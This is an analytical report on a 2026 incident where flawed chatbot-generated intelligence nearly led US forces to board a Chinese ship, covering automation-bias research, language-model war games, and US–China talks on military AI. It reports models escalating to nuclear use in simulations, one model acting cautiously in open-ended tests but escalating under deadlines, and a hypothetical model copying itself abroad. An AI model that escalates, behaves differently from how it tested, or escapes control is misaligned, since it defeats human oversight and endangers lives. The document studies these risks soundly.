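
No government has confirmed the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not reply to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026).

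### What later accounts added

Several details now circulating with the story did not come from CNN. AFP noted that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. Huxiu nevertheless writes that CNN reported it was taking nuclear components to Iran, which is a natural guess given the war.

Huxiu also credits a senior analyst with rereading the report at the last moment and declaring it completely unfounded. In CNN's account, unnamed "officials" looked more closely at the report, and the phrase "entirely false" came from a source speaking to the reporters months later. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, but that analyst was the person who wrote it. Crediting one experienced skeptic with catching the error suggests a remedy that the known facts do not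 support.

The most important addition is Huxiu's claim that the ship was the reason the United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Its evidence is the order of events: CNN published its story on September 18, negotiators met in New York on September 20, and China's foreign ministry released the agreement on September 26. Huxiu concedes that neither government has connected the ship to the agreement. Two days is very little time for a news story to lead to a diplomatic proposal, and The Jerusalem Post reported on September 19 that Trump and Xi were already expected to discuss AI. American officials may have known about the ship since the spring, so it could have influenced them privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

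Chinese commentators used the story to argue for such arrangements. On the day of the New York talks, the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). In it, Shen Yi of Fudan University called cooperation a practical requirement for crisis management and said it need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

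One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but a precedent suggests a less drastic outcome. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for about three weeks before Saudi and Chinese officials, with American advisers present, searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The United States refused to apologize, and the affair is still a grievance in China. Intelligence errors about Chinese cargo therefore predate the use of chatbots. But in 1993 the two governments had weeks to argue, and the ship was not in the middle of a war. If armed Americans had boarded a ship without warning in 2026, there would have been much less room for error.

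### Why the check came late

A person was formally in control at every stage of the episode. The analyst chose to trust the chatbot, and commanders chose to act on the report. The chatbot could not send aircraft, and Directive 3000.09 did not apply to it because it was not a weapon. A government that had promised to keep humans in charge of the use of force could have boarded the ship without breaking that promise.

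The analyst was the first person who could have caught the error and, with access to the intelligence about the manifest, the best placed to do so. Later reviewers were less likely to catch it, because adding reviewers helps little when each relies on the one before. Anyone who received raw chatbot output would have known to be careful with it. The second use of AI removed that clue by putting the same conclusion into the usual format, so later readers probably assumed that an analyst had already checked it.

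Nobody boarded the ship, but the episode is limited evidence that human review works, because a near miss becomes known only if somebody catches the error. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. Nobody has published how many of them people found in time. The military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, though its principles call for AI to be traceable and for personnel to exercise appropriate judgment. It intends to give leading AI models to all three million of its civilian and military personnel under Hegseth's January strategy.

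A far worse mistake in the same war may have had little to do with AI. An American missile hit an Iranian elementary school, killing more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign who blame human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* blames the software more, but also points to a missed note that identified the building as a school. Preliminary findings reported by CNN and cited by Air Force Times indicated that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. If so, a reviewer who checked the target against the same intelligence would have approved it, whether a person or an AI had proposed it.

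American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. If a careful check took half an hour, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours, the work of about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. That is a small number for the US military, and planners can check fixed buildings long before a war starts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But a shortage of trained reviewers can leave too little time for review. Shanahan also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it.

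### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task, with a computerized aid for some and only the instruments for the rest. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. In a later study, the same researchers and a colleague found that two-person crews did no better than individuals.

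The largest experiment on a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the former Pentagon official Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Participants made a first identification and could then receive a suggestion attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn measured who changed their answer.

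Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered. The researchers compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so they did not show that a short course increases automation bias. Still, armed forces that are giving chatbots to everyone will soon have many people with a little knowledge of AI. The participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, and officers might be more careful or more used to following procedure.

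Evidence from radiology suggests that expertise helps but is not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
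|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Only five of the radiologists were in the most experienced group, so the last row is a rough estimate. All the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so they had more evidence to examine than the commanders did in the case of the ship.

Research on chatbots supports the same conclusion. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton business school study of an effect that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call "cognitive surrender". They gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and secretly varied whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying for correct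 answers and giving immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Participants were not told which answers were wrong, so the study better supports the conclusion that people fail to notice errors than Defense One's claim that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

The 25-point gain matters too, because a reviewer who rejected everything a good system proposed would make more mistakes than one who accepted everything. A good reviewer can tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, but in most of these experiments people did that badly.

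### Language models in war games

A second group of experiments tests what advice language models would give in a crisis. The 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest because companies have long since replaced the models tested.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play all eight countries in an invented world. Over 14 simulated days, each country could choose among 27 actions, from waiting or negotiating to a full nuclear attack. Some games began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and tended toward arms races. A few games ended in nuclear use. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and one reason it generated for a nuclear strike was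 that the country had the weapons.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts, who played a US–China crisis in teams, with OpenAI models given the same scenario. People and models made many of the same broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted sharply when the scenario or instructions changed. When the researchers had a model simulate the discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with one another far too easily, so a leader who asked it to argue both sides would have heard little disagreement. Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

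In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others. The models also tended to give less aggressive advice when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. Two rivals using the same model could therefore get systematically different advice about the same crisis, and neither would know unless it had tested for this.

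The most discussed recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, 21 in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and an action from a scale running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two did not have to match. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

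In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range and intended for military targets. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) understated this result when it reported that the models almost always chose to threaten nuclear use. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Nuclear threats provoked escalation more often than retreat. Unintended escalation occurred in 18 games.

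Payne's result on deadlines is the most directly relevant to human control. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and won none of them. In games with a set last turn, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time. A developer who tested it only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was cautious.

### From simulated crises to real ones

These games don't show what a real government would do. The models were playing leaders, and Payne doubts that anyone plans to give a machine that job. The game's text defined winning, and no lives were at stake. A model trained on decades of strategy books and thrillers may produce nuclear strikes because those stories often include them. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often anything would happen outside them, and newer models could behave quite differently.

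Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But Proud Prophet, a 1983 game that involved the secretary of defense, ended in a massive nuclear exchange. The rules and scenarios of these games differed from Payne's, so comparing the rates of nuclear use would mean little.

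A deployed system would also have a narrower task, and its developers would test it for that task. No one has reported that the chatbot in the ship case recommended an attack. It got a fact wrong, and people chose an aggressive response that would have been reasonable if the fact had been right. A model that never recommended force could have made the same mistake. The war games are a useful warning that a model's advice can change with a deadline or a phrase in its instructions, but the experiments on automation bias are a better guide to the danger most likely to reach a president.

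### What a useful review requires

A signature could satisfy a rule that only requires human approval. The cargo ship alarm and the experiments suggest several things a stronger rule would have to cover.

Reviewers need enough time to examine the evidence, and the rule has to specify what happens if they run out. In a conventional operation, commanders can usually wait. A president facing a missile warning may have only minutes, but a rule could still treat an AI assessment that nobody has had time to check as unconfirmed.

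They also need information that did not pass through the same system. For the ship, this meant the intelligence about the manifest rather than a polished report on it. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made the same point to the *Global Times*, recommending the traditional practice of checking multiple sources. Asking the chatbot again is a poor substitute. In a Princeton study from February 2026, which Defense One also describes, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule by testing their guesses with an AI. An ordinary chatbot mostly gave them examples that fitted what they already believed, which made them more confident. People who got unbiased examples found the rule five times as often. A report should therefore state where AI contributed, so a commander doesn't mistake two outputs of one model for two sources.

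Someone must have the authority to refuse, and be able to use it without ruining their career. The officials who stopped the boarding evidently had that authority. An officer who halts an operation because of a doubtful report will sometimes be wrong, and will then have to explain why a real shipment got through. Caution was already respectable in parts of the military. In May, AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported cautious remarks from senior officers and featured Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command. In nuclear warning, the equivalent is an officer who may decline to confirm an alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

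In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar system correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. The crew had independent information but very little time. One officer warned that the plane might be a commercial flight. The captain heard the warning and fired anyway, and the officer could not stop him. Because the crew misread a system that was correct, a rule that simply encouraged officers to distrust computers would not have helped.

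Finally, a government needs to know whether its reviewers catch errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects one in five of the wrong ones. Forty errors get through, yet the log shows a human decision in all 1,000 cases. Airports test screeners by inserting fictional images of weapons into baggage scans and recording how often the screeners spot them. The armed forces could test reviewers the same way with false intelligence reports, and would learn more from the results than from counting approvals.

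In nuclear warning, such tests would have to stay well away from the live system. On November 9, 1979, a training scenario got into the operational computers of the North American air defense command and appeared as a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, but officers checked the data coming directly from the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

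## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026 and the agreement on military AI

The AI talks that began in Geneva under Biden never had a second round. Neither government formally ended them, but a trade war broke out soon after Trump returned to office in 2025.

In July 2025 the two governments published competing AI plans within three days of each other. The United States planned to counter Chinese influence in international AI bodies. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in Shanghai. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. His objection did not rule out a direct agreement with Beijing.

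Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and agreed on a truce in the trade war. China's account of the meeting listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious disease among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, and did not mention weapons. Within days Hegseth said that he and China's defense minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems. The governments discussed AI and military communications again in 2026, but in separate talks.

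### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On May 14 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was traveling with him, told CNBC (2026) that the two countries would create a safety protocol for AI. He also argued that the United States could hold such talks because it was in the lead. This argument may reassure Americans who dislike negotiating with China, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be suspicious, because it implies that Washington would be less willing to talk if China caught up.

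No protocol appeared over the summer. The leaders had discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) pointed out before their next meeting in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. They had done more on trade, chartering a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment at the same summit.

### New York and Washington in September

AI talks resumed in New York on Sunday, September 20, as part of a trade negotiation. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side, which included the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the trade agenda, then mentions the AI discussion in one sentence. Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation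 mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

In 2024, diplomats and national security officials led the American side. Giving the talks to He Lifeng and Bessent has advantages, since both are close to their presidents and the New York session was the eighth round of a negotiation that has continued through a trade war. But both are economic officials, and the same talks also cover chips and tariffs. Neither government has named a defense official who took part.

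Trump received Xi at the White House on September 24. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the results from the American side, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the part on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list.

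| Subject | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)"; says both leaders agreed to use the term | "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it to exchange views on risks and benefits | They "agree on the establishment" of it, for the same purpose |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | They "agreed to establish" one | They "agree to establish" one |

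The two texts match closely, so officials had probably settled the wording in advance, as they had for the nuclear sentence in Lima. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which makes sense if the New York session was the first. Neither text's passage on AI mentions weapons, military decisions or human control. Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report, but neither government included this in its list.

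The dispute over the name could matter later because American documents now use "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Most specialists in either language would take the term to mean a system far more capable than people, which would exclude the simple image-recognition software in a drone. A Chinese official could therefore read a channel for "SI incidents" much more narrowly than the White House intends. The Chinese text avoids this problem by not using the term.

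### The memorandum on military crises

The planned military agreement comes at the end of the Chinese list, outside its eight numbered points. The two armed forces are to sign, "as soon as possible" but with no specific deadline, a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention". The Chinese text does not connect the memorandum to AI or describe what it would contain. According to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), both governments announced faster work on military crisis communications. The report cites China's foreign ministry for the memorandum. Neither government appears to have announced a signing since.

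The memorandum could be more useful than the AI channel for some accidents involving AI. If American forces had boarded the Chinese cargo ship in the spring, Chinese commanders would have needed to reach their American counterparts quickly, even if nobody yet knew that a chatbot had caused the mistake. But a military hotline helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to take a call from the US defense secretary. A memorandum that only added another phone line would not solve this problem. One that required a reply within an hour might help, though either side could still break the rule in a crisis.

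### The channel for AI incidents

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent pressed for the AI channel at the New York talks, and that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was still no public information in mid-November on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Treasury and He Lifeng's office may run it, since they negotiated it, but neither government has confirmed this.

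Bessent came closest to a definition when he said, in the same EconoTimes report, that each government should be able to warn the other quickly after a serious incident with one of its own models. His remark leaves much undefined, as three cases show.

In the first, a Chinese company loses control of a model, which copies itself onto servers in other countries. This is clearly a serious incident involving a Chinese model. China would have a reason to warn others, because it might need their help to shut the copies down.

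If criminals used a freely available Chinese model to attack American hospitals, Washington would probably want the channel to cover it, since Bessent complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Beijing could answer that the model had worked as designed and that the criminals were responsible.

The cargo ship is the hardest case. To warn China through the channel, the United States would have had to reveal that it was preparing to board a Chinese ship. It could have told China after the mistake was discovered, but only by admitting an embarrassing failure that nobody outside the military had noticed. In military cases like this one, a warning is most valuable during the operation, when a government also has the strongest reason to keep quiet.

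The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is a better precedent for the AI channel than the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, because it specified what each side had to report. The hotline was a teleprinter link that the leaders could use for anything. Under the 1971 agreement, each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they could create such a risk. An AI version could list, for instance, the loss of control over an armed drone outside a country's own airspace.

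Even a well-defined channel would not let either government verify what the other told it. If Chinese drones hit an American ship and Beijing blamed a software failure, a US president would have to decide whether to believe that, probably before anyone could examine the software. A government that attacked deliberately could give the same excuse.

### Whether the November dialogue met

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). This is the clearest sign that the dialogue was meant to cover human control, although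 Bessent was not referring specifically to weapons.

A week later, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come. As of early December, neither government seems to have reported a separate session or published a list of participants. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. In the latter case, specialists from the two countries have not yet had a chance to work on details in the dialogue. There is also no public evidence that defense officials have taken part.

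### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Three people have given differing public accounts of what the two leaders said to each other about AI, or had such accounts published in their name.

Trump spoke first, in an interview with NBC the same day. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi were both strongly interested in superintelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not discussed what these would be. In that report, he does not mention weapons in connection with AI.

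In the Chinese account, published that evening, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The readout's sentence on AI gives Xi's view; it does not record an agreement or mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. The readout does use the word "agreed" elsewhere, about a plan of action for the whole relationship.

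Bessent gave the third account to CNBC on November 20, after returning to Washington. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed on two points: a person should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he put it differently, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

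Neither government appears to have published a text of this understanding, and Beijing does not seem to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version. None of the three accounts mentions nuclear weapons when discussing AI. Bessent's version would cover a nuclear strike only by implication, as a major military action. The joint declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Putin that day did not mention AI. It promised talks on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

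Bessent may have presented Xi's general remark about human control as a more specific military agreement. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements and had little else to report, since he described the trade discussion as "robust" without giving details. Trump's vagueness about the guardrails also fits this explanation.

But Xi may have agreed in conversation to something that China preferred not to write down. There is a precedent in Lima, where the American readout included a line on military AI and the Chinese one left it out. China's silence about Bessent's account is weak evidence in its favor. The Chinese foreign ministry contradicts American officials when it thinks they have misrepresented Beijing, as it did in April 2025, when Trump said that tariff talks were under way. It has less reason to do so here, because Bessent's account makes both presidents look responsible.

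The Lima promise appears in almost identical words in both countries' readouts, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would also cover conventional forces, where the two militaries are much closer to using autonomous systems. So far, only one side has described it publicly.

### "Major", "involved" and "autonomous"

Bessent's televised answers are the only wording available, though it would be unfair to read them as a legal text. Any written version would have to deal with the same problems. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

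His three sentences describe three different rules. The first requires a person to be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes. The second prohibits autonomy only in major actions, which implies that AI may act autonomously in minor ones. The third covers only the launch of a major operation.

Suppose a Chinese or American officer sends 200 drones to search a stretch of sea near Taiwan for an hour and sink any landing ships or warships they find. This satisfies the third rule, because a person launched the operation. It satisfies the first only if the officer's order counts as involvement in each target the drones later choose. If "involved" means that somebody approves each target, the drones could not operate once the enemy jammed their radio links. Both armed forces want autonomous drones largely for that situation.

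Whether the drones break the second rule depends on which definition of autonomy applies. They are autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because they pick and attack their own targets. They are probably not autonomous under China's 2018 definition, which requires the absence of human control during the entire process, because an officer started the process. The description of autonomous weapons that both countries accepted in Geneva in September would cover the drones, since the officer chose a class of ships rather than particular ships. It would be a natural definition to use, but neither government has linked it to the Shenzhen understanding.

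A missile-defense crew may not have time to approve each interception. If 40 missiles approached an air base within a minute, the crew would have a second and a half for each, so it would switch the battery to automatic mode and watch. The United States probably hasn't promised to give up this option, because Directive 3000.09 already exempts such defenses from senior review. China presumably wants the same freedom for its own air defenses. A workable agreement would have to explicitly permit this, or define "involved" loosely enough to include a crew that is ready to press a stop button.

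| Case | A person is "involved" in any decision | AI is not "autonomous" in major actions | A person "launches" any major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer sends 200 drones, which choose their own targets | Kept, if the order to launch counts | Broken, on the Geneva description | Kept |
| A crew watches a missile-defense battery in automatic mode | Kept, if watching counts | Kept, if interceptions are not "major" | Probably does not apply |
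| Software sends the 200 drones without an order | Broken | Broken | Broken |

"Major" might refer to the number of weapons, the importance of the target or the consequences, and these often differ. A single drone that hit an American aircraft carrier would be a small operation with enormous consequences, as would an automatic battery's mistaken shot at a crewed reconnaissance plane. Boarding the cargo ship would also have taken few troops. A rule based on size would miss all these cases. A rule based on consequences would include them, but commanders cannot know the consequences before an attack, so they would need a test they can apply in advance, such as whether the target has people on board or belongs to a nuclear-armed state.

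All three rules forbid software that starts a large attack by itself. Neither country is known to have such a system or to have announced plans for one. Like the Lima statement, the understanding mainly prohibits something that neither side is trying to do. If "involved" includes giving the initial order, it places almost no limits on the drones that both countries are buying. Under that reading, the Pentagon would also not have to change its directive.

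### Chips and model copying

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in data centers outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, remained the best China could buy under license. Bessent said the H200 had drawn few Chinese orders because China was trying to build its own industry. In September, Stan had reported that the licensed chips were still not selling.

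Bessent insisted that the rivalry had "nothing to do" with the understanding on military AI. Cold War history partly supports him. For decades, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union through a committee known as CoCom, yet the two superpowers still negotiated nuclear missile treaties and a hotline.

AI is a harder case because the chip controls and the promise of restraint concern the same technology. One stated purpose of the American controls is to slow China's military use of AI. Washington is therefore asking China for restraint while openly trying to keep China's military AI inferior, and Beijing may suspect that any rule on human control will favor the side with better systems. The 2024 AI talks in Geneva became partly an argument about this. In 2026 the same dispute did not prevent the September agreements or, if Bessent is right,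 the Shenzhen understanding.

One reason may be that China now has more to bargain with. In 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need, and the September fact sheet shows that Washington was still trying to restore supplies. This gives both governments a strong interest in keeping the trade talks going. The AI dialogue is part of those talks, so it benefits too, but a breakdown over tariffs or minerals could also stop it.

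American complaints about copying make it harder to share technical information. They are usually about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April Kratsios accused mainly Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale. China denied the accusation. Distillation is a common technique that developers use legitimately on their own models, so the dispute is over whether Chinese companies did it deceptively and against the terms of service.

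These accusations complicate Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models. A good test for dangerous abilities can reveal what the strongest models can do and how their makers get them to do it. American officials who believe that China is already copying these models will not want to share such tests. They could more safely share general procedures, such as how an armed force checks that its reviewers notice false targets.

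China has also begun to protect its own technology. On October 16 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. But ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. Before showing Americans how they test an unpublished model, Chinese specialists might have to find out whether doing so counts as an export.

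### Taiwan and Trump's view of regulation

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. According to Xinhua, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. China had suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, including one worth about $360 million.

A much larger sale to Taiwan, worth more than $11 billion, did not have the same effect when the Trump administration approved it in December 2025. China imposed sanctions on American defense companies and held large military exercises around the island, but Xi still hosted Trump in May 2026 and went to Washington in September. Beijing seems to decide case by case whether it gains more by suspending talks in protest or by continuing them, and in 2026 it had a trade truce to preserve. If that truce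 fails, the AI dialogue and the military memorandum would be easy to suspend.

Trump's attitude to regulation is a further obstacle. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On November 19, the day he told NBC about minimum guardrails, he said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong rules to control superintelligence and would not allow them, BigGo Finance reports. He may have been distinguishing between rules for companies, which he dislikes, and a promise between two presidents about their armed forces, which costs American companies nothing. That would explain why his administration votes against UN resolutions on military AI but claims credit for an agreement with Xi.

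Trump's position also limits what the understanding could become. An agreement that applied only to the two armed forces might fit within it, but one that required defense contractors to build in a stop button, or to keep records for foreign inspectors, would look much more like the regulation he has promised to refuse.

### What analysts make of it

The more hopeful assessments concern the process. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Wu after the Washington summit that the emphasis on working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This is a reasonable reading of the September summit, because a memorandum and a staffed channel might outlast the two leaders' time in office, unlike their friendship.

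George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls. He thought the two sides might want to begin with something easy, which could also build trust. On this view, slow progress on AI is expected and not a sign of bad faith. But Washington and Beijing have made farm deals before, including a large purchase agreement in 2020, without becoming any more willing to discuss their weapons.

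Sceptics point to how little the governments have written down. Berkowitz raised the missing definitions in September, and nine days after the Shenzhen meeting Udinmwen was still asking how the military understanding would work. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that other analysts doubt the friendlier relationship will last and expect the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test it.

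Specialists outside government have meanwhile started working on the details. In October the Brookings Institution held a discussion in Washington on practical steps for the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The glossary of AI terms from Brookings' unofficial talks with Tsinghua University would be a useful start for officials who have to define "autonomous" in both English and Chinese.

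### The meeting planned for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. Reuters expects that meeting to deal with the tariff cuts, which are not yet final, and the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. The governments have not announced that AI will be on the agenda or given a date for signing the military memorandum.

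The two presidents could clarify a lot in Miami without negotiating a long document. If both readouts included the same sentence on military AI, as the readouts after Lima did on nuclear weapons, that sentence would show whether China accepts Bessent's account and whether it is willing to use the word "military", which Beijing avoided in its Shenzhen readout.

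## Earlier US–China pledges and how a new one could be checked

If both governments published the same sentence on military AI in Miami, each would still have to decide whether to believe the other. They faced the same problem with earlier promises about hacking, emergency calls, and the behavior of ships and aircraft. None of those promises concerned AI, but they are the best evidence of how the two governments treat a political commitment once it becomes inconvenient.

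### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In the early 2010s, American officials accused Chinese military units of breaking into company networks to steal designs and business plans. On September 25, 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama promised that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking, or "knowingly support" such theft, to give businesses a competitive advantage. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), they also agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year and to set up a hotline for problems with each other's requests for help in investigations.

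The pledge left both governments free to spy for political and military purposes. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered that hackers, probably Chinese, had taken records on more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments* reports that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of salutes them for what they did".

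The best public figures on what followed come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American company that investigates break-ins, counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups it believed to be Chinese, including 182 into American networks. Intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

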